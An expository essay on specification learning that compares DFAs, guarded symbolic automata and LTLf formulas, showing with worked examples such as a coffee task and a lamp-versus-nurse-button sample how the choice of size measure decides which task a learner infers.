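# How the Simplest Task Depends on Notation: Automata, Guarded Automata and Temporal Formulas

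## What does it mean to call a task simple?

Specification learning means inferring a formal description of a task from examples of behaviour. Each example is a recorded episode labelled as a success or failure, and the output is a rule precise enough for a computer to classify new episodes. *LTLf Learning Meets Boolean Set Cover* (Bathie, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to the 1970s, when Wegbreit and Caplain proposed ways to generate properties of programs automatically. Researchers in robotics and reinforcement learning have since used it to turn demonstrations into goals. Learning specifications is useful because people write them slowly and make mistakes in them. *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?* (Neider and Roy, 2025) describes the shortage of usable specifications as a major bottleneck for software verification.

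Many rules fit any finite set of episodes, so a learner needs a way to choose among them. The usual choice is the simplest rule that fits, which requires a measure of simplicity. In practice, the measure is the size of the written rule, counted in states, transitions, symbols or bits, and the same rule can be small in one notation and large in another.

### Why learners take the simplest task

A proposition is a yes-or-no fact about one time step, such as "the agent is at the coffee machine" (c) or "the agent is at the office" (o). A letter assigns true or false to every proposition, and can be written as the set of propositions that are true. Two propositions give the four letters {}, {c}, {o} and {c,o}, and k propositions give 2^k. A trace is a finite sequence of letters that records one episode. A task is the set of traces that count as success.

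A task is consistent with a labelled sample if it accepts every positive trace and rejects every negative one. Suppose the sample has one positive trace, ({c}, {}, {o}), and two negative ones, ({o}, {}, {c}) and ({c}, {}). The designer may have meant "get coffee, then reach the office", but the sample also fits "be at the office on the last step", "be at the office on the third step", and "produce exactly the trace ({c}, {}, {o})".

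More examples remove some of these rivals, but some always remain. *Characterizing LTL Formulas by Examples* (2026) gives a case. The task "p holds at the first step" differs from "p holds at the first step or n steps later" only on traces more than n steps long. Every finite sample has a longest trace, so for large enough n the two tasks agree on the whole sample.

Consistency alone is also too easy to achieve. Habermehl and Loulergue (2026), in *Passive Learning of Symbolic Automata over Monotonic Algebras*, point out that an automaton accepting exactly the positive examples is consistent but generalises nothing. Neider and Roy explain how to do the same with logical formulas. For each pair of a positive and a negative trace, one can write a formula describing the first step at which the two differ, and Boolean combinations of these formulas will separate any sample. The resulting formula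 is a long list of accidental differences between traces. Requiring small size rules out such formulas, provided the sample is large compared with the rule behind it. But if the sample contains no negative traces, the smallest consistent formula is "true", which every trace satisfies.

A second reason is readability. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (2026) looks for the smallest formula because shorter formulas are generally easier to interpret, and it allows some traces to be misclassified to get a shorter one.

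The third reason is a theorem by Blumer and colleagues (1987, *Occam's razor*) that a fast method of finding a nearly minimum hypothesis consistent with the observations is enough for learning in Leslie Valiant's sense, in which the learner must, with high probability, end with a hypothesis that rarely errs. The proof rests on a counting argument. Under a fixed binary code for tasks, at most 2^(s+1) − 1 tasks have a code of s bits or fewer, because there are only that many such bit strings. A task that misclassifies more than a fraction ε of the traces the environment produces has a chance below (1 − ε)^m of fitting m independently drawn traces, so the chance that any such task of at most s bits fits them all is below 2^(s+1) · (1 − ε)^m. With s = 20 and ε = 0.1, 182 traces bring this bound under one per cent.

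The counting argument assumes only that somebody chose the code before looking at the traces. Any code has few short descriptions, whatever they stand for, so a different code gives the same guarantee to a different collection of tasks. *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, a contribution to a debate in the philosophy of science, observes that readers could easily take the original papers as meant to justify Occam's razor, at least for noiseless and independent samples. The argument supports choosing a short description in a fixed code, but it does not help in choosing the code.

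### One task in three notations

The running example is the task "get coffee, then reach the office, possibly at the same step". It comes from OfficeWorld, a grid of 9 by 12 cells that Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) use to illustrate their method in *Reward Machines*, and which has become a standard test case. Parać, Nodari and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels*, state the task in English as going to the coffee machine and then going to the office, which leaves open what happens if one cell is both. Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues (2020), in *Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning*, explicitly count seeing both on the same tile as success. The example here follows them, so the one-letter trace ({c,o}) is in the task.

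The first notation is the deterministic finite automaton, or DFA. It has a finite set of states, one initial and some accepting, and a table that gives the next state for every combination of state and letter. A run starts in the initial state and follows the table for each letter of the trace in turn. The automaton accepts the trace if the run ends in an accepting state. Three states are enough for the coffee task.

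| State | {} | {c} | {o} | {c,o} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q0 (initial): no coffee yet | q0 | q1 | q0 | q2 |
| q1: coffee, office still to come | q1 | q1 | q2 | q2 |
| q2 (accepting): done | q2 | q2 | q2 | q2 |

With three states and four letters, the automaton's table has 12 entries, one for each pair of state and letter. The trace ({}, {c}, {}, {o}) belongs to the task because it takes the automaton from q0 through q0, q1 and q1 to q2. The trace ({o}, {c}) does not belong to the task because it leaves the automaton in q1.

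Much of this table is repetition. In state q1, only the value of o matters, yet the table has separate entries for {o} and {c,o}. A symbolic automaton avoids this repetition by labelling each transition with a guard, a Boolean condition on the propositions, and takes the transition when the current letter satisfies the guard. Habermehl and Loulergue motivate the idea with text in the UTF-16 encoding, where an ordinary complete automaton would need 2^16 transitions out of every state. For the coffee task, the guard c ∧ ¬o ("c and not o") leads from q0 to q1, c ∧ o leads from q0 straight to q2, and ¬c loops at q0. From q1, o leads to q2 and ¬o loops. State q2 has a single loop with the guard "true". These six guarded transitions replace the table's 12 entries.

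Furelos-Blanco and colleagues draw nearly the same automaton. They leave the loops implicit, a change in notation that reduces the number of transitions to three. They also add a fourth, rejecting state, which changes the task itself, because in OfficeWorld an agent that steps on a decoration breaks it and ends the episode.

A reward machine is a finite automaton of this kind with an output. At each step a labelling function converts what has just happened in the environment into a letter, the machine makes the matching transition, and its output determines the reward of a reinforcement learner, an agent that adjusts its behaviour by trial and error to collect more reward. In the simplest version the output is a number, which for the coffee task is 1 on either transition into q2 and 0 on every other transition. Toro Icarte and colleagues describe coffee delivery as a machine with two states,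 since they keep terminal states in a separate set. An agent trained on an inferred task therefore collects reward for satisfying that task, even where it differs from the one the designer intended. On any distinguishing trace, which one of the two tasks accepts and the other rejects, training either rewards a failure or withholds reward from a success.

The third notation is linear temporal logic on finite traces (LTLf), which adds operators about time to Boolean formulas. De Giacomo and Vardi define its meaning in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* as follows. X φ ("next") is true at a step if there is a next step and φ is true there. φ U ψ ("until") is true if ψ is true now or at some later step, and φ is true at every step from now until just before that one. F φ ("eventually") is true if φ is true now or later, and G φ ("always") is true if φ is true now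 and at every later step. A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at the trace's first step.

In this logic the coffee task is F(c ∧ F o), which is true when c is true at some step and o is true at that step or a later one. Because F includes the present step, the formula covers the case where both are true at the same step, whereas the guarded automaton needs a separate transition for it. De Giacomo and Vardi also list a pattern called "ordered occurrence", in which the second event must come strictly later than the first. That is a different task, which excludes ({c,o}).

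The coffee formula's syntax tree has the nodes F, ∧, c, F and o, so its size is 5. This size depends on conventions. F φ is officially an abbreviation for "true U φ", and without the abbreviation the formula has 7 nodes. Conventions for counting negation also vary. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) counts a negated proposition as a single leaf, so G(p → F(¬q)) has size 5, while counting every symbol would give 6.

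Every LTLf formula has an equivalent DFA over truth assignments, as *DeepDFA* (2026) recalls, but some DFAs have no equivalent LTLf formula. De Giacomo and Vardi give "the episode has an even number of steps" as an example of something that no LTLf formula can express, although a DFA for it needs only two states. So a task can be small in one notation and impossible to express in another.

### The task and its encoding

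It is easy to slide from "this formula is short" to "this task is simple". Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Demonstration Informed Specification Search*, have a pair of definitions that keeps the two apart. A concept is a set of complete paths through an environment; it corresponds to what is here a task. A representation class is a set Φ of written objects, DFAs for instance, together with two maps:

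encode: Φ → {0,1}*  and  concept: Φ → C,

where C is the collection of concepts under consideration. The first map turns each object into a string of bits, and it is injective, meaning that no two objects share a string. The second gives the concept that the object describes. The size of an object φ is then the length of its code, size(φ) = |encode(φ)|. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues admit that the distinction may look pedantic, but they depend on it. Their learner weighs how well a task explains the demonstrations against how probable the task was beforehand, and they let size stand in for the negative logarithm of that prior probability. A longer code then makes a task less credible before any evidence comes in.

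Under this definition, size is a property of the written object. The concept map can, and usually does, send many objects to the same concept. For example, the formulas G F o and F G o have different codes but describe the same task on non-empty finite traces, because both are true exactly when o holds on the last step. On infinite traces, the two formulas mean different things.

One can still define the size of a task in a notation as the size of the smallest object in that notation that describes it. By tree size, the coffee task needs five nodes. On traces of one letter, a correct formula must agree with c ∧ o. With the usual Boolean connectives and X, F, G and U, only a few formulas of four nodes or fewer do so, and each wrongly rejects at least one of the traces ({}, {c,o}) and ({c}, {o}).

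"Be at the office on the last step" fits the three-trace sample from earlier, and has tree size 3, as G F o, and a DFA with two states. Nothing smaller fits the sample by either measure, so a learner that minimises states or nodes will return this task, or another of equal size, instead of the coffee task the designer wanted. Adding one positive trace, ({c}, {o}, {}), rules out the office task.

The following are the competing measures of simplicity, with their values for the coffee task. The guard sizes count a negated proposition as one node.

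| Measure | What it counts | Coffee task |
|---|---|---|
| States | States of the automaton | 3 |
| Transitions | Table entries, or guarded transitions | 12 entries, or 6 guarded transitions |
| Guard size | Nodes in the syntax trees of the guards | 3 for the largest guard, 10 for all together |
| Tree size | Nodes in the formula's syntax tree, repeats included | 5 |
| Shared size | Distinct subformulas | 5 |
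| Bits | Length of the code in a fixed encoding | 27 for the table, 20 for the formula |

For DFAs, the number of states usually serves as the only measure of size. Fisman, Frenkel and Zilles (2021) explain in *Inferring Symbolic Automata* why this is reasonable for DFAs but fails for automata with guards. With a fixed alphabet, a DFA's number of states bounds the size of its whole transition table. A guard, however, can grow without limit while the number of states stays the same, and several simple transitions can often replace one complicated guard. Fisman et al. therefore measure a symbolic automaton by three numbers: the number of states, the largest number of transitions leaving any state, and the size of the largest guard. For the coffee automaton, each of these is 3.

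Tree size and shared size are equal for the coffee formula because no subformula occurs in it twice. They differ when a subformula repeats. Neider and Roy's example, (p U G q) ∨ X(G q), has 8 nodes as a tree but only 6 distinct subformulas, because G q and the q inside it each appear twice.

The bit counts in the last row come from deliberately plain codes, which assume that the reader of the code already knows how many states and propositions there are. Two bits can name any of three states, so the 12 table entries take 24 bits, and marking which states accept takes three more, for a total of 27. The formula's nodes are written in the order F, ∧, c, F, o. Each node is one of nine symbols (c, o, ¬, ∧, ∨, X, F, G, U) and so needs four bits, for a total of 20. Other codes give other totals. For example, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues list only the DFA transitions that lead to a different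 state, which are 4 of the 12 entries in this table. The lower total for the formula therefore doesn't establish that the task is simpler as a formula, since a more compact code for tables or a larger set of logical symbols could reverse the order.

### States as classes of histories

The number of states has a stronger claim than the other measures to be a feature of the task itself. The reason is the Myhill-Nerode theorem, a classical result of automata theory. Call two histories u and v equivalent for a task L if no continuation tells them apart:

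u ≡ v  exactly when, for every continuation z, uz is in L if and only if vz is in L.

The theorem states that a DFA for L exists exactly when this relation has finitely many classes, and that the smallest DFA has one state per class.

The coffee task has three classes of histories. The first contains the histories without coffee so far, including the empty history. It also contains ({o}), because an office visit before the coffee makes no difference to what follows. The second contains the histories with coffee but no office visit at that step or since, and the third contains those that have already succeeded. The continuation ({o}) separates the first class from the second because it completes the task only when the coffee is already there. The empty continuation separates the third class from the other two because only the histories in the third class are already successes.

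The smallest DFA for a task has exactly one state per class. With fewer states, two histories from different classes would lead to the same state, and every continuation would then give both the same verdict. But by definition, some continuation gives them different verdicts. One can build a DFA with the classes as its states, because adding the same letter to two equivalent histories leaves them equivalent. Any two smallest DFAs for a task differ only in the names of their states.

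Angluin's L\* learning algorithm finds the classes, and the continuations that separate them, by asking a teacher whether particular traces belong to the task. *A Verified Implementation of the L\*-Algorithm in Lean* (Mascherbauer and Aichernig, 2026) implements L\* in the proof-checking language Lean and proves that the DFA the algorithm learns is never larger than the smallest one for the target.

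The smallest automaton is unique for a given task, but a learner with a finite sample must find the smallest among all the automata that fit the sample. These describe many different tasks, and several may tie for smallest. The search is also hard. *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which defines "minimal" as having the fewest states, uses a general-purpose logic solver and raises the permitted number of states until the solver finds a consistent machine. So the theorem gives the number of states a clear meaning for each candidate, but does not establish whether fewer states make a candidate more likely to be the intended one.

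Formulas have no equally direct counterpart to these classes. Roy and Huang remark that the link between observed behaviour and the structure of the learned model is weaker for temporal logic than for automata, and give this as a reason for developing separate learning methods. The smallest formula for a task need not be unique, as G F o and F G o show, and its nodes do not correspond to classes of histories. For example, the coffee task has five formula nodes and three classes, and neither number can be derived from the other.

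## Can the notation decide which task is learned from the same traces?

In the office sample, counting states and counting formula nodes led to the same wrong task. The two measures can also lead to different tasks, and an example with a single proposition is enough to show it. Let p mean "the button is pressed". Every step is then either a press, written p, or a step without a press, written ∅. A designer labels five short traces:

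- successes: [p], [∅ p] and [p ∅]
- failures: [∅] and [p p]

Only six non-empty traces have one or two steps, so these labels cover all of them except [∅ ∅].

### The only automaton with two states

A DFA with one state accepts either every trace or none, so it cannot fit the sample. A DFA with two states, the initial state q0 and another state q1, can fit the sample only if one state accepts and the other rejects.

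Suppose q0 is the accepting state. Since [p] is a success, a press in q0 must lead back to q0. But then a further press also ends in q0, and the automaton accepts [p p], which the designer labelled a failure. So q0 rejects and q1 accepts, and the labels now force every entry in the table:

- [p] is a success, so a press leads from q0 to q1.
- [∅] is a failure, so a step without a press stays in q0.
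- [p ∅] is a success, so a step without a press stays in q1.
- [p p] is a failure, so a press leads from q1 back to q0.

The remaining trace, [∅ p], stays in q0 on ∅ and moves to q1 on p, as required. There are 64 ways to fill in a two-state automaton over two letters (16 tables, each with four choices of accepting states), and only one fits the traces. It changes state at every press and accepts after an odd number of presses. We call this task D.

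Ulyantsev, Zakirzyanov and Shalyto (2016), in *Symmetry Breaking Predicates for SAT-based DFA Identification*, define the standard learning problem for DFAs as finding one with the fewest states that is consistent with the sample. Any learner that solves this problem exactly must return D. Their method starts from a tree with one node for each beginning of a sample trace. Here there are six: the empty history, p, ∅, p p, p ∅ and ∅ p. A logic solver then tries to colour the nodes with a given number of colours, and nodes of the same colour become one state. With two colours, the empty history, ∅ and p p merge into q0, and the other three merge into q1. *Efficient Decomposition Identification of Deterministic Finite Automata from Examples* (2025) reports that existing methods typically build a tree and then search for the smallest automaton in the same way.

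### Three more tasks that fit

Many other tasks agree with the five labels. Three of them have short formulas:

- A, "exactly one press": ¬p U (p ∧ ¬X F p)
- B, "exactly one press in the first two steps": (p ∨ X p) ∧ ¬(p ∧ X p)
- C, "some press, but not on both of the first two steps": F p ∧ ¬(p ∧ X p)

The formula for A requires a press with no press before or after it. The sizes below are for the formulas as written, counting each negation as a node. Shorter formulas may exist for the same tasks.

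| Task | DFA states | Tree size | Shared size |
|---|---|---|---|
| D: odd number of presses | 2 | no formula | no formula |
| A: exactly one press | 3 | 9 | 7 |
| B: exactly one press in the first two steps | 5 | 10 | 6 |
| C: some press, not on both of the first two steps | 5 | 8 | 6 |

Like the task "the episode has an even number of steps", D has no LTLf formula. An LTLf learner must therefore return some other task, whichever measure of formula size it uses. A learner that minimises DFA states returns D from the same five traces, so the task learned does depend on the notation.

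The state counts for the other tasks follow from which histories an automaton must distinguish. For A, these are no press, one press, and more than one. B and C both need an initial state, a state for a press on the first step, a state for no press so far, and two states for verdicts that no later step can change. Their tables differ in a single entry. After [∅], another step without a press makes failure permanent in B, while in C it leaves the automaton in the same state.

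A is one of at least seven different three-state tasks that fit the sample. No sample trace continues after [p p], so an automaton with a separate state for that history can have any transitions out of that state. Ulyantsev and colleagues adapt their method to find all the smallest automata for a sample, but with these labels the adapted method would find only D.

D's lead over A also depends on a convention about DFAs. Ulyantsev and colleagues require every state to have a transition for every letter, so the state for "more than one press" counts towards A's size. Another common convention leaves out transitions that can only lead to failure, and rejects a trace when no transition matches its next letter. Under that convention A needs two states, one before the press and one after it. D still needs two, and no other two-state automaton fits the sample, so D and A would tie.

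### Tree size and shared size rank A and B differently

A is simpler than B by tree size, with 9 nodes against 10, but B is simpler by shared size, with 6 distinct subformulas against 7, because B has more repetition. B contains p four times and X p twice, so counting each subformula once removes four nodes. A repeats only p, which appears three times, so counting it once removes two.

Bathie and colleagues measure tree size, the number of nodes in the syntax tree, while Neider and Gavran (2018), in *Learning Linear Temporal Properties*, measure shared size, the number of distinct subformulas. Given only A and B, a learner that minimizes tree size would choose A, and one that minimizes shared size would choose B. With C included, C has the smallest tree size and ties with B for the smallest shared size. Neider and Gavran's learner has no rule for such ties and returns whichever of the smallest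 formulas its solver finds. They note that several smallest formulas with different meanings can fit the same sample, and leave the choice among them to future work.

A and B differ by a single node under each measure, and small changes in counting can remove this difference. If F p is written out as "true U p", A's tree size rises to 10, the same as B's. If ¬p counts as one leaf, as in Roy and Huang's rule for negated propositions, A's tree size falls to 8, the same as C's. How the formula is written also matters. *Progress, Justness and Fairness in Modal μ-Calculus Formulae* (2024) treats "exactly" as "at least" combined with "at most". Written that way, A becomes F p ∧ ¬F(p ∧ X F p), which has 10 nodes and 7 distinct subformulas.

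### Adding one operator

B is long because the logic has no single symbol for "one or the other but not both". Exclusive-or (xor) is such a symbol: "x xor y" is true when exactly one of x and y is true. With it, B becomes

p xor X p,

which has tree size 4 and shared size 3. B had the largest tree of the three formulas, and now it has the smallest by either measure, although the set of traces it accepts is exactly the same as before.

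Whoever builds the learner chooses the operators. Neider and Gavran list eight (and, or, not, implies, F, G, U and X), but not exclusive-or. Adding it to a learner that enumerates formulas takes little work. Bathie and colleagues point out that the enumeration they build on, which lists formulas in order of size, works with any operators as long as a program can easily compute whether a trace satisfies a formula that uses them.

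Exclusive-or saves more than most operators would. Without the symbol for implication, "x implies y" becomes ¬x ∨ y, which still mentions x and y once each. The corresponding replacement for "x xor y" is (x ∨ y) ∧ ¬(x ∧ y), which mentions both twice. When one exclusive-or sits inside another, the copies multiply. Take the task "an odd number of presses in the first n steps", which extends B from two steps to n and agrees with D on all traces of at most n steps. For n = 3 its formula is p xor X(p xor X p). The sizes for general n are:

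- 3n − 2 nodes with exclusive-or
- 9 · 2^(n−1) − 8 nodes after replacing every exclusive-or in this way
- 5n − 4 distinct subformulas after the same replacement

For ten steps, these are 28 nodes, 4,600 nodes and 46 distinct subformulas, so the one-node difference between A and B can grow very large. A 1,000-node formula with no repeated subformulas would be simpler than the 4,600-node formula by tree size but far more complex by shared size.

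A better translation avoids the exponential growth in this family. The ten steps behave like ten separate propositions, and in ordinary propositional logic, changing the set of operators increases formula size only polynomially. Berkholz, Kuske and Schwarz (2024), in *Boolean basis, formula size, and number of modal operators*, credit this result to Pratt and show that it fails for modal logic, a relative of temporal logic with an operator for "at some successor state". In modal logic, removing the two-way implication ↔, the negation of exclusive-or, can force an exponential increase in tree size.

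Berkholz and colleagues trace the difference to a property they call local monotonicity. An operator has it if, for each argument, changing that argument from false to true can only raise the result or only lower it, whatever the other arguments are. Conjunction, disjunction, negation and implication have this property. Exclusive-or lacks it, because making x true makes "x xor y" true when y is false and false when y is true. Berkholz and colleagues prove that, up to polynomial factors, every complete set of Boolean operators allows formulas as short as one of two standard sets: and, or and not, or the same three with ↔ added.

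*Boolean Basis and Succinctness of Modal Logic and Computation Tree Logic* (Pfau, 2026) extends the exponential gap to computation tree logic, a temporal logic in which the future can branch. Pfau also observes that removing ↔ increases formula size very little when repeated subformulas count once. This shared size therefore depends much less than tree size on whether exclusive-or is available as an operator. Pfau names linear temporal logic as a candidate for future work, so these results do not establish how much exclusive-or can shorten formulas there in the worst case.

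### Where the four tasks disagree

All four tasks reject [∅ ∅], the only trace of one or two steps without a label. They therefore agree on all traces this short, and labelling [∅ ∅] would not distinguish them. They first disagree on traces of three steps.

| Task | [p p p] | [∅ p p] | [∅ ∅ p] | Ten-step traces accepted, of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | accept | reject | accept | 512 |
| A | reject | reject | accept | 10 |
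| B | reject | accept | reject | 512 |
| C | reject | accept | accept | 767 |

No two tasks accept the same ones among the three traces, and on longer traces the tasks differ widely. Of the ten-step traces, exactly ten contain a single press, while D accepts half and C accepts about three quarters. B accepts as many as D, but D depends on every step and B on none after the second.

### Two designers with the same labels

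D describes an ordinary device, though it may look like a mathematician's answer. The textbook *Computer Organization and Design Fundamentals* gives a light bulb as an example of a very simple state machine, with a switch that moves it between the states "on" and "off". Suppose a designer wants a robot to leave such a lamp on. If the lamp is off at first and each button press toggles it, the intended task is D. The designer would label [p], [∅ p] and [p ∅] as successes because the lamp ends up on, and [∅] and [p p] as failures because it ends up off.

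Another designer wants a robot to press a button once to call a nurse, and regards a repeated call as a fault. In [∅] the robot never calls, and in [p p] it calls twice. The other three traces each contain exactly one press. This designer gives all five traces the same labels as the lamp's designer, but the intended task is A.

The samples are identical, so a learner that sees only the labelled traces cannot tell the two designers apart. If it minimises the number of states in a complete DFA, it returns D both times. D is right for the lamp but wrong for the call button, where a reinforcement learner trained on D would collect full reward for calling the nurse three times. D and A disagree on the 502 of the 1,024 ten-step traces that have three, five, seven or nine presses. An LTLf learner can never return exactly the task the lamp's designer wants. It may also fail to return A for the call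 button, because C's formula is smaller than A's by both tree size and shared size. A label for [p p p] would distinguish the two designers, but neither has any reason to supply it unless asked.

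## What do Boolean guards change?

With one proposition there are only two letters, so a guard has nothing to abbreviate. When there are more propositions, guards shorten the automaton. A short sample then contains only a few of the letters, and the guards also determine what the automaton does on the rest.

### The smallest number of states stays the same

For a fixed task, guards do not change the smallest possible number of states. Take a symbolic automaton in which every state has exactly one true guard for each letter. Replacing each guard with the list of letters that satisfy it gives a DFA with the same states and the same verdicts. Conversely, replacing the letters that lead from one state of a DFA to another with a Boolean formula that is true for exactly those letters gives a symbolic automaton with the same states and verdicts. Fisman and colleagues reach the same conclusion through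 the Myhill-Nerode classes.

The second step assumes that the guard language can describe every set of letters. Suppose instead that a notation allows only one transition from any state to any other, and that every guard must be a conjunction of propositions and negated propositions. Consider the task "at some step, an odd number of p, q and r are true", for which a DFA needs two states. A conjunction that guarantees an odd number must mention all three propositions, because flipping a missing one would make the number even. Each such guard matches a single letter, so the four odd letters need four accepting states. By the same argument, the four even letters need four rejecting states, and the minimum rises from two states to eight. Such restrictions occur in practice. *fbSAT* (Chukharev and Chivilikhin, 2019) describes an earlier learner for industrial controllers whose guards were conjunctions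 of a fixed size.

### A sample that fits 4,096 automata

Guards do affect the choice among automata with equally many states. Suppose a designer labels these traces:

- successes: [{p}] and [{p,q,r}]
- failures: the empty trace, [∅] and [{q,r}]

A DFA that fits the sample needs at least two states. With two, the initial state must reject, because the empty trace is a failure, and the other state must accept. The labels determine four entries in the initial state's row, with {p} and {p,q,r} leading to the accepting state and ∅ and {q,r} leading back to the initial state. The letters {q}, {r}, {p,q} and {p,r} do not occur in the sample, so there are 2^4 = 16 ways to complete this row. No trace continues after a success, so all eight entries in the accepting state's row are free and can be filled in 2^8 = 256 ways. Therefore 16 × 256 = 4,096 two-state DFAs fit the sample. Each describes a different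 task, because none of them has a smaller equivalent and the smallest DFA for a task is unique apart from the names of its states.

The 4,096 candidates all have the same number of states, so a learner that minimises only states returns whichever its search reaches first. The candidates do differ in guard size. The proposition p is true in both successful letters and false in both failing ones, so "p", with size 1, can guard the transition to the accepting state.

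The other 15 possible guards each depend on all three propositions. The four labelled letters cover every combination of values for p and q, and the label always agrees with p, so a guard that ignores r must be equivalent to p. The same holds for a guard that ignores q. A guard that ignores p has the same value on {p} and ∅, which have different labels. Each of the 15 guards therefore has at least three leaves and two connectives, or five nodes, as p ∧ (¬q ∨ r) does.

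One of the 15 is "an odd number of p, q and r". In disjunctive normal form, which allows only a disjunction of conjunctions, it becomes

(p ∧ ¬q ∧ ¬r) ∨ (¬p ∧ q ∧ ¬r) ∨ (¬p ∧ ¬q ∧ r) ∨ (p ∧ q ∧ r).

*On the Complexity of Symbolic Finite-State Automata* (Fisman, Frenkel and Zilles, 2021) counts a negated proposition as one node. By that count, each of the four conjunctions has five nodes, and three disjunction nodes join them, for a total of 23. No shorter disjunctive normal form exists, because every conjunction must mention all three propositions.

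The guards "p" and "an odd number" agree on the four labelled letters and disagree on the other four. On {q}, for example, the automaton with the guard "p" stays in the initial state, while the one with "an odd number" moves to the accepting state. A designer could want either. Suppose a stairwell lamp is wired to three switches so that it is lit exactly when an odd number of them are up, and p, q and r are true when the first, second and third switches are up. A designer who wants the lamp lit will give the same four labels as a designer who cares only about the first switch. The guard "p" has 1 node and "an odd number" has 23, so preferring smaller guards favours the second designer's task.

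The accepting state's row also needs guards. The smallest choice is a single transition with the guard "true", leading either back to the accepting state or to the initial one. Returning to the accepting state gives the task F p, "p at some step", while returning to the initial state gives a task in which the step after a success always cancels it. With the guards p and ¬p in the initial state, both automata have three guard nodes in total, so minimising the total reduces 4,096 candidates to two. Minimising only the largest guard leaves eight, because the accepting state's guards may then also test any single proposition.

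A convention about loops breaks the remaining tie. In the encoding used by *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026), a reward machine stays in its current state whenever no guard on an outgoing transition is true, so the loops can be left out. F p then needs one node, and the task tied with it needs two.

The same convention has a very different effect on a table of letters. If only entries that change the state count towards size, the smallest automaton has just two entries, {p} and {p,q,r}, both in the initial state, while F p needs four. A learner using this measure would return a task that treats every unseen letter as a failure. Written as a guard, the same choice is p ∧ ((q ∧ r) ∨ (¬q ∧ ¬r)), which has nine nodes, while p has one. Chukharev and Chivilikhin raise a related objection to a learner whose guards specify the value of every input: its models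 "do not generalize to unseen data".

### Fewer states or smaller guards

State count and guard size can also rank two tasks in opposite orders, as they do for "an odd number of p, q and r at some step" and "p, then later q", where q must come at a strictly later step than p. The automaton for the second task stays in its first state until p holds, then in its second until q holds, and then remains in an accepting state. It needs three states, but each guard is a single literal or "true".

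| Task | States | Entries in the letter table | Largest guard | All guards together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd number at some step | 2 | 16 | 23 | 47 |
| p, then later q | 3 | 24 | 1 | 5 |

The guard sizes are for guards written in disjunctive normal form. The odd-number automaton has two guards of 23 nodes, one for odd letters and one for even, and a loop with the guard "true".

The odd-number task and "p, then later q" both fit a sample with the success [{p}, {q}] and the failure [∅]. They differ on [{q}], which only the odd-number task accepts, and on [{p,q}, {p,q}], which only "p, then later q" accepts. Given these two candidates, a learner that minimizes states or table entries would choose the odd-number task, and one that minimizes guard nodes would choose "p, then later q".

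Fisman and colleagues describe an automaton by three numbers, which are its number of states, the largest number of transitions leaving a state, and the size of its largest guard. This triple is (2, 2, 23) for the first task and (3, 2, 1) for the second. They introduced it to analyse algorithms. For example, if the automata for two tasks have n₁ and n₂ states and at most m₁ and m₂ transitions out of each state, the standard automaton for the intersection has n₁ × n₂ states and up to m₁ × m₂ transitions out of each, and its guards are conjunctions of the original guards. The triple does not determine which of two automata is simpler when one has fewer states and the other has smaller guards, so a learner needs a further rule to choose between them.

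Chukharev and Chivilikhin's tool, fbSAT, minimises the number of states first and then the total number of guard nodes. They tested it on a controller with ten yes-or-no inputs, which operates a manipulator that picks up workpieces. An older method chose one automaton with the fewest states and then shortened its guards. From 49 recorded scenarios, both methods found automata with eight states, but the guards had 60 nodes in total with the older method and 39 with fbSAT. Several automata tie for the fewest states, and the one the older method chose did not have the smallest guards. fbSAT took about 72 minutes, compared with 36 seconds for the older method, and more than 14 hours when it searched without a heuristic cut-off.

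In the same experiments, allowing larger guards reduced their total size. From ten scenarios, a limit of three nodes per guard gave an automaton with 38 guard nodes on 18 transitions, and a learner that minimised the largest guard would have stopped there. Raising the limit to five nodes reduced the total to 25 nodes on 16 transitions.

### Neat and normalized automata

An automaton's guards can take several forms, and Fisman and colleagues concentrate on two. A normalized automaton has at most one transition from any state to any other, so its guards may be complicated. A neat automaton allows several transitions between the same two states, but each guard must be a conjunction of atomic conditions. The odd-number task has the triple (2, 2, 23) as a normalized automaton with guards in disjunctive normal form, and (2, 8, 5) as a neat one. The neat automaton's initial state has eight outgoing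 transitions, one for each letter, so it needs as many transitions there as the letter table does.

Turning a neat automaton into a normalized one is easy: join all the guards between two states with "or". In the other direction, one rewrites each guard in disjunctive normal form and makes every conjunction a transition of its own. Fisman and colleagues calculate that an automaton of size (n, m, l) becomes one of size (n, m · 2^l, l). The number of states does not change, but the number of transitions may grow exponentially with the size of the guards. A guard that causes such growth is

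(a₁ ∨ b₁) ∧ (a₂ ∨ b₂) ∧ … ∧ (a₁₀ ∨ b₁₀).

A guard that requires at least one proposition from each of ten disjoint pairs can be written as a formula with 39 nodes, but its disjunctive normal form needs 1,024 conjunctions, one for each way of choosing a proposition from every pair. A measure that counts transitions would therefore give the same task very different sizes depending on whether the automaton uses one transition with the whole guard or a separate transition for each conjunction.

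Despite this cost, Fisman and colleagues see advantages in working with neat automata and converting them to normalized ones at the end, for instance to draw a diagram. Many operations on automata must check whether a guard can be true. If the guard is a conjunction, this means looking for two conditions that contradict each other. Checking an arbitrary formula is the satisfiability problem, which no known algorithm solves quickly in every case.

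The smallest neat automaton for a task need not be unique. The example that Fisman and colleagues give has three propositions and a guard that is true for {p}, {p,r} and {p,q,r}, in the notation used here. No single conjunction covers exactly these letters, but two different pairs do:

- p ∧ ¬q, together with p ∧ q ∧ r
- p ∧ r, together with p ∧ ¬q ∧ ¬r

Each pair has two transitions, a largest guard of five nodes and eight nodes in total, so the pairs tie on all three measures. The pair p ∧ ¬q and p ∧ r would be shorter, but both guards are true for {p,r}, and a deterministic automaton may have only one transition for each state and letter. The single normalized guard for the three letters is p ∧ (¬q ∨ r), which is among the 16 guards that fit the earlier sample. The tie does not affect which task a learner returns, but two learners may return different smallest neat automata for the same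 task. The Myhill-Nerode theorem rules this out for DFAs.

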